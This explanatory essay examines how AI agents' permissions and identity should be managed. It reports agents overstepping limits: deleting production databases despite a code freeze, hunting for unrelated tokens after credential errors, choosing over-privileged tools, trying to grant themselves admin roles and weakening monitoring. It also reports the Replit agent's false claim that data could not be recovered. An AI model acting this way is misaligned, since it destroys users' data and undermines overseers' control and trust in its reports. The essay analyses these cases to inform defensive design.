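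AWS also warns that developers add permissions as an agent gains tools and often don't remove old ones. It gives no figures on how many permissions people or agents leave unused, so it bases its principle on reasoning about what could go wrong. One of the best-known cases of something going wrong happened at AWS.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system behind Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate"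 a customer-facing system* summarizes the newspaper's findings.

Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the outage affected one service in one region, no customers asked about it, and any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorization by default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The newspaper reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon denies that this outage affected AWS.

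Kiro had a person's permissions but lacked one of the safeguards that normally apply to people. It isn't clear from the accounts why. If AWS required a second engineer to approve a manual change but not the same change by Kiro, a shared enforcement layer would have helped. But if the misconfigured role let anyone who used it make changes alone, Kiro was already subject to the same layer as people, and that layer didn't require a second approval. Amazon's explanation fits the second possibility better, as does its later decision to make peer review mandatory.

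Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". That is hard to reconcile with AWS's own advice that broad roles are more dangerous for agents because agents don't exercise human judgement. An engineer could have deleted the environment by hand, but would probably have hesitated because it was a live system that customers used. Amazon is more convincing when it says that correct permissions would have prevented the outage whoever made the change.

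Amazon gave a similar explanation for later incidents. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that its systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have", and that the cause was unrelated to AI. Internal documents had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, but CNBC reported that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

### Replit's deleted database

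In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the app's production database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. SaaStr says that Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. Replit had no way to enforce the freeze. It also used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent could write to it.

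The agent then wrote to Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data, but he did (Fortune, 2025). It also wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done.

Here too, the agent had the permissions a person would have, but not the safeguards that apply to a person. A code freeze can work as a mere instruction to engineers because anyone who ignored eleven warnings would expect to lose their job, a risk the agent didn't face. But Replit also lacked a separate test database, which would have protected Lemkin from his own mistakes. He hadn't realized that the test and live versions shared a database, so he could have deleted live data himself while testing.

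Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The company responded by separating the test and live databases for everyone and giving the agent less authority than its user. According to Replit, the agent now can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy, while a user can still turn on editing and change live data by hand.

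The agent can still change the live database indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies any structural changes the agent made in the test database to the live one. Such a change could remove a column that still contains data. Replit flags these changes and waits for the user to approve them, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the warning.

### When a tool or credential fails

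In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Auth0's *AI Agents Are Not Users* (2026), the agent was working on a test system when its credentials didn't match, and it found a token with enough permissions and used that instead. Auth0, which sells identity products, blames the decision to give an agent the access a human operator would have.

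A powerful token can sit in a file for years and do no harm because its owner never uses it. An agent trying to get past an error may go looking for such a token. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens.

Experiments suggest that errors often lead agents to use more authority than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database. The ordinary tools failed at first with temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

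Six of the models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35 tasks.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on the same tasks with and without errors. Without errors, two Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. With errors, they used one before trying all the ordinary tools in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks. The third model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no such increase.

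The researchers also tested whether it would help to label each tool with its level of privilege and tell the model to prefer the least powerful tool that would work. The table shows results for the five larger models they tested, with errors turned on.

| Model | Used a powerful tool: no guidance | Used a powerful tool: labels and instruction | Finished without one: no guidance | Finished without one: labels and instruction |
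|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 57.0% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 39.3% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 51.3% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 2.4% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

Claude seldom used a powerful tool, but it finished few tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors instead of trying again. With labels alone, several models tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels can supplement enforcement but not replace it.

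Agents also choose more authority than they need even when nothing has failed. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose among "skills", written instructions for a kind of task. Depending on the model, 35.5% to 52.7% of choices failed, nearly always because the skill was broader than the request required. The prompt didn't tell the models to prefer narrow skills, so this measures their default behavior.

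All three experiments used simulated choices and outdated models. They also include no results for people doing the same tasks, so they can't show that agents use excessive authority more often than people do. They do show that a company can't count on an agent to leave a permission unused just because the task doesn't require it.

### How carefully people approve

A company could keep an agent's permissions broad but ask a person to approve each action, which would put human judgement back into the decision. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced an automated check as the default for many users, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but it doesn't prove that they approve commands carelessly, since most commands are probably safe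 and a user may reject a plan simply because it is a poor one.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 testers whom Anthropic hired through a research company. The company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. In 110 cases, neither would have stopped the command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

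The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than developers whose own data was at risk. That removed much of the fear of consequences, which is one of the safeguards in question, so real developers may do better than 13.6%. The low stakes don't explain the decline during a session as well, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

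Under the two-person rule, if each reviewer independently missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, about 75% of those commands would still get both approvals. Peer review like Amazon's should work much better if reviewers see only a few important changes and have time to examine them.

Many users avoid some or all of the permission prompts. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run without asking, which is nearly as permissive. Together, these groups gave Claude more or less free use of the shell, and they make up almost half of active users if the percentages cover all of them, or about a quarter if they cover only those with rules. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

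Some of these users may be supervising differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can keep a long task on track, but it is unlikely to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

An automated check misses things too. In an earlier Anthropic test of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude went further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

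### Authority to change the rules

Some permissions let their holder change the enforcement layer. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamperproof, but somebody must be able to update its rules. Companies give this authority to a few administrators and rely on their judgement and accountability. An agent with an administrator's permissions can change the rules that are supposed to restrict it.

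Suppose Ana's manager administers the customer database, which has a rule that agents may not delete records. The manager asks an agent to clean up duplicates, and the rule blocks it. If the agent has all of the manager's permissions, it can remove the rule and then delete the records. The database would allow both steps, because the manager is allowed to change rules. AWS's condition keys don't prevent this if the agent can edit the policy that tests for them.

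An agent could weaken controls while trying to finish an ordinary job. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If the employee was allowed to assign that role, a check of the employee's permissions would not have stopped it. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their work.

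By default, auto mode blocks an agent from disabling logs or changing its own permission settings. But a language model decides whether an action breaks this rule, so the control can fail in the same ways as the rest of auto mode. It is more reliable to leave these permissions out of the agent's role, even if its user has them. This works only if the agent can't get them indirectly, such as by creating a new administrator account, as ServiceNow's example agent did, or by using an administrator's token left in a file.

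Administrators would then lose an agent's help with a tedious part of their work, though they could keep some of that help by having the agent draft changes for them to apply. Anthropic's experiment suggests that showing administrators a command and asking them to approve it would be a poor safeguard. A list of who would gain access to what would be easier to judge. Ordinary software could compile that list by comparing the old rules with the new ones, much as Progent's solver checks for added permissions.

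### Correcting permissions for everyone

People who favour equal treatment can reply that permissions too broad for an agent are too broad for a person. A typing error caused a major outage at AWS in 2017 (King, 2017, *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week*). After the Replit deletion, Bradley (2025), in *Replit AI*, pointed out that developers with direct access to production are also at risk from a virus or forgetting which database they are using. On this view, companies should fix the permissions for everyone, and the agent will then be safe under the same enforcement layer.

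This is right about many of the failures described here. Separating test and live databases and removing old tokens protect against people's mistakes as well as agents'. Ana's company could limit refunds to 20 a day for each employee, including any that an agent issues for them. Ana would rarely notice the limit, but it would cut the most an agent could refund in her name in one day from $100,000 or more to $10,000.

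But some permissions have to be broad because nobody can predict when a person will need them. Any of Ana's 5,000 customers might call tomorrow, so she needs access to all their records, while her agent needs only the one for the current ticket. Someone also has to be able to repair a live database or change the access rules. If a company removed those permissions from everyone, its staff couldn't do their jobs, and if it passed them on to agents, it would be relying on judgement the agents may not have.

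Limiting a new agent's permissions is also easier than cutting back those of longtime staff. The agent can start with a narrow role, and its developers can add permissions as they find it needs them. Removing permissions that staff have had for years requires finding out which ones they still use, including those they need only once a year.

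## Whether a service should know that the caller is an agent

A company can give Ana's agent a narrower role than Ana's only if the database can tell their requests apart. If the agent logged in with Ana's password, every check would treat its requests as hers, and every log would record them under her name.

### What an identical path hides

Suppose Tuesday's log shows that Ana opened 300 records, when she normally opens about 30. If she opened them herself, her manager will want to ask why. If the agent opened them, someone should search that day's tickets for a planted instruction. The log entries are the same in both cases, so Ana can't show that she didn't open the records, and a dishonest employee could blame the agent for something they did by hand.

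The agent would also be hard to stop. An administrator could cancel a separate agent credential and leave Ana working, but if the agent uses hers, the administrator has to lock her out too, and may hesitate to do so on a mere suspicion. The company also couldn't limit the agent to $50 refunds, because the database couldn't distinguish its requests from Ana's. OAuth's record of the acting party and AWS's marks on agent calls are both meant to show when a request comes from an agent.

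Hiding that the caller is an agent has an advantage, though, because a service that can't recognise agents can't treat the people who use them worse than everyone else. An online shop might quote agents higher prices, or turn them away because they ignore its advertisements. Someone who relies on an agent because the shop's pages are hard to use would lose the most. Ana has little reason to worry about this, since her employer runs the agent and gains nothing by obstructing it, but on the open web the site and the agent may belong to competitors.

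### Three proposals for the open web

*Towards an Agent-First Web* would give an agent the same presumption of access as its user, "no more, no less," but would still let the site know that it is dealing with an agent. Each request would carry headers that identify the agent, the person it represents and what it intends to do. Sites would limit how fast agents make requests instead of shutting them out, and would publish their rules in a file called agents.txt. This file would replace robots.txt, which sites have used since 1994 to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages.

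The headers could reduce users' privacy. People read many sites without logging in, and a header that named the person behind every request would end this anonymity for anyone using an agent.

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that a user who is entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to do so through an authenticated agent. The agent should disclose its purpose and who authorized it, and the platform should disclose how it treats agents, since platforms now often secretly block them or give them worse service. Any restrictions should address concrete harms by the least restrictive means. If agent traffic slowed a shop's servers, for example, the shop could limit the rate of requests but would have trouble justifying a ban.

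They mainly argue that a delegate only exercises an entitlement the user already has. They contrast this with older bots, most of which did things no human visitor could, such as copying all of a competitor's prices. But an entitlement like Ana's access to 5,000 records may be safe only when used at a person's speed and with a person's judgement, so much depends on how strictly regulators or courts interpret "concrete harms".

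Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat the question as one of property. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy act as their representative, using only privileges they already have. The holder must be able to revoke this authority. Zhang and Xu use an economic model with a user, an agent developer and a platform to examine who should control the right.

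In an invented example, adapting an agent to one shop costs a developer $40, and the agent then creates $100 of value. The model divides gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. If the shop can block the agent, creating the $100 requires the shop, the user and the developer, so each gets about $33. The developer would lose about $7, so it doesn't build the agent. If the user has a protected right to delegate, the user and developer can create the $100 without the shop's consent. They get $50 each, which leaves the developer a $10 profit.

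A protected right of access can leave developers with too little reason to pay for safeguards. If a $5 safeguard would prevent $20 of expected harm, but $18 of that harm would fall on the shop and its other customers, the developer would be spending $5 to save itself $2. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certification. A platform couldn't refuse an agent that meets standards for authorization, auditing, security and rate limits merely because the operator is a machine, but it could exclude any other agent. Their simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't estimate how large these effects are in practice.

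| Proposal | Default | When a site may restrict an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited access | The agent gets its user's access | When the agent makes requests too fast |
| Delegation with disclosure | A strong presumption of access | When the site can point to a concrete harm and no milder measure would do |
| Certified delegation | Access depends on certification | When the agent fails the standard |

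All three proposals call for agents to identify themselves, so none of them supports sending agents through exactly the same path as human users. They differ on who has the burden of proof. When an unknown developer's agent tries to use a shop, the disclosure proposal requires the shop to justify keeping the agent out, while certification requires the developer to show that the agent is safe. Certification is likely to favour large companies, because a hobbyist may not be able to afford the audit, and a platform with influence over the standard could regain its veto by making the standard hard to meet. The disclosure proposal's presumption of access could instead let in harmful agents, because a shop may have little evidence about a new agent until it has done some damage.

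Different sites can use different defaults. Zhang and Xu find that user control is more attractive when most of the value comes from the user's and agent's contributions, and platform control is more attractive when other people's privacy or identity protection matters more. An agent that compares public train times needs less scrutiny than one that reads a user's private messages, which contain other people's data.

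### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have been considering a dispute of this kind since late 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorize this, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string (the text a browser uses to identify itself), which would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

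In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet agent was shopping on a person's behalf (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff*, 2025). Perplexity argued that an agent has its user's permissions, while Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves and accept a platform's refusal (Digital Watch, *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*).

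Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and a similar California law. A 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures gave it a useful precedent. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook revoke Power Ventures' access even though users had shared their passwords with Power Ventures. Perplexity answered that Comet's users, not the company, had accessed Amazon's servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

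In March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. The court found that an agent may break the law by entering accounts on a site that prohibits agents, even with the user's permission (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). On this view, an agent needs both the user's consent and the site's. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

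On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how the Comet browser works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. Comet runs on the user's computer. Its Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions such as where to go next, and the browser then makes the request to Amazon. The clearest account of this is in a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and four other organizations filed in support of Perplexity.

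The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's description of the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel therefore treated the user as the one who had accessed Amazon, with the tool's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make people criminals just for using an AI browser.

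This ruling is much narrower than the inherited-access principle it resembles. The panel limited it to the meaning of "access" on these facts, and Ropes & Gray warn that an agent whose own servers contact a site might be treated differently. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser would be one such case. A site has much the same interest in knowing about the agent wherever the browser runs, so the ruling is a poor guide to whether agents should identify themselves.

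The panel also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A contract claim can succeed where a hacking claim fails. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's collection of public data from LinkedIn didn't count as unauthorized access, but a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether sites might now sue the people who use agents. Goldman sees a risk that ordinary users will be held liable because they didn't check whether each site allows agents, but accepts that sites need some power to keep out hostile traffic.

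Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint leans on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The August ruling relied on a particular account of what those servers do, so a finding that the account was wrong could revive the hacking claim. No court has yet decided whether Amazon may insist that agents identify themselves.

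### What a signed request proves

Even if Perplexity had agreed to name the Assistant in a user-agent string, Amazon couldn't have relied on the string alone. Any program can put any text in it, so a scraper can pose as a well-known agent, and an agent can pose as an ordinary browser.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is trying to solve the first of these problems with signatures. An agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key at a known address on its own website. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of each request, such as the name of the site it is contacting and the time the signature expires, and sends the signature with the address of the public key. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature,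 which nobody without the private key could have produced.

A site can then admit one operator's agents and refuse another's, or give each a different rate limit. If an operator's agents misbehave, the site can block that operator without affecting ordinary visitors. The signed site name and expiry time also make a copied signature harder to reuse on another site or much later.

The signature on an agent's request identifies whoever holds the key, usually the operator. It doesn't show that a user asked for the request. If an agent misreads "find me a blender" and orders one, the order can still have a valid signature. A login cookie sent with the request shows that the agent has someone's session, but not what that person agreed to. The site would need separate evidence of consent, such as a token from the user that names the agent and sets a spending limit, or the user's confirmation of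 the order.

A signature also cannot establish the agent's purpose. The same operator might sign requests for a customer comparing two blenders and for a competitor copying the whole catalogue. The operator could state the purpose in a signed header, but the signature would show only who made the statement, not whether it was true. An agent that follows a planted instruction still signs its requests as usual.

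If an operator put the same private key in every copy of a program like Comet, which runs on users' own computers, someone would extract the key and sign their own requests with it. The operator would have to sign requests on its own servers or give each copy a different key. Signing is also voluntary, so a missing signature doesn't show that a visitor is human.

### Why operators hide their agents

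Voluntary identification works only if operators gain something from it. Suppose a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself and detects 60% of those that don't. An operator that identifies its agents can complete no tasks there, while one that hides them can complete 40%. Better signatures wouldn't change this, because they would only make agents that identify themselves easier to block.

Amazon's conduct gives operators reason to expect that agents that identify themselves will be blocked. Late in the year, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had blocked ChatGPT-User, the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, which announces its name. Perplexity knew before Comet's release that Amazon didn't want Perplexity's agents, so identifying the Comet Assistant would have meant giving up access to Amazon altogether.

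Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September 2026, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords, which go into secure storage. Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which restaurants can decline to work with. This comparison is a better argument for requiring agents to identify themselves than for letting services refuse them, because a customer's agent uses an account that Amazon has already given the customer.

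Only some of Amazon's objections concern security. Constantin reports a complaint that agents bypass the personalisation in Amazon's shopping pages. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant. Still, sites can have good reasons to object to agents. Zhang and Xu point out that automated use can add to a site's load and weaken the signals it uses to detect fraud.

When site owners try to block agents and agent operators try to evade detection, each side tends to bring about what it fears. Pattison and colleagues describe agents that use their users' cookies, solve CAPTCHAs, and imitate human scrolling and mouse movements. Attackers do the same things. When legitimate operators also hide their agents, site owners have less reason to think the hidden agents they catch are harmless, so they tighten their defenses against all of them.

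Certification would encourage operators to disclose their agents by guaranteeing access to those that identify themselves and follow the rules. A law that penalized either concealment or arbitrary blocking would also encourage disclosure, though a ban on concealment alone would not help honest operators, because sites could still block their agents. A site could also act on its own by admitting identified agents with modest limits and blocking only those that hide what they are.

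### Where the operator can insist

Ana's company issues the credentials, so it doesn't have to persuade agents to identify themselves. It can give each agent its own credential and refuse requests from any agent without one. It can also cancel an agent's access without locking out the user, and it has no commercial reason to penalize agents for disclosing that they are agents. AWS is in a similar position with its cloud customers. It marks calls made by agents and lets the customer decide how to treat them, while Amazon's online store, which has the same parent company, turns agents away.

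The company's control is incomplete, because Ana could install a browser like Comet and have it use the customer database's web pages, and its requests would look like hers. But the company can block the program because it manages her laptop, or forbid her to use it because it employs her, while a public website can't do either to its visitors.

The same company probably also runs a website where customers ask for refunds, and some of them will send agents. There, like Amazon, it can't reliably tell which visitors are people, so rules that apply only to identified agents won't protect it from unidentified ones. If it would be dangerous for an agent to redirect a refund to a new bank account, the website has to require a second login factor from everyone who tries.
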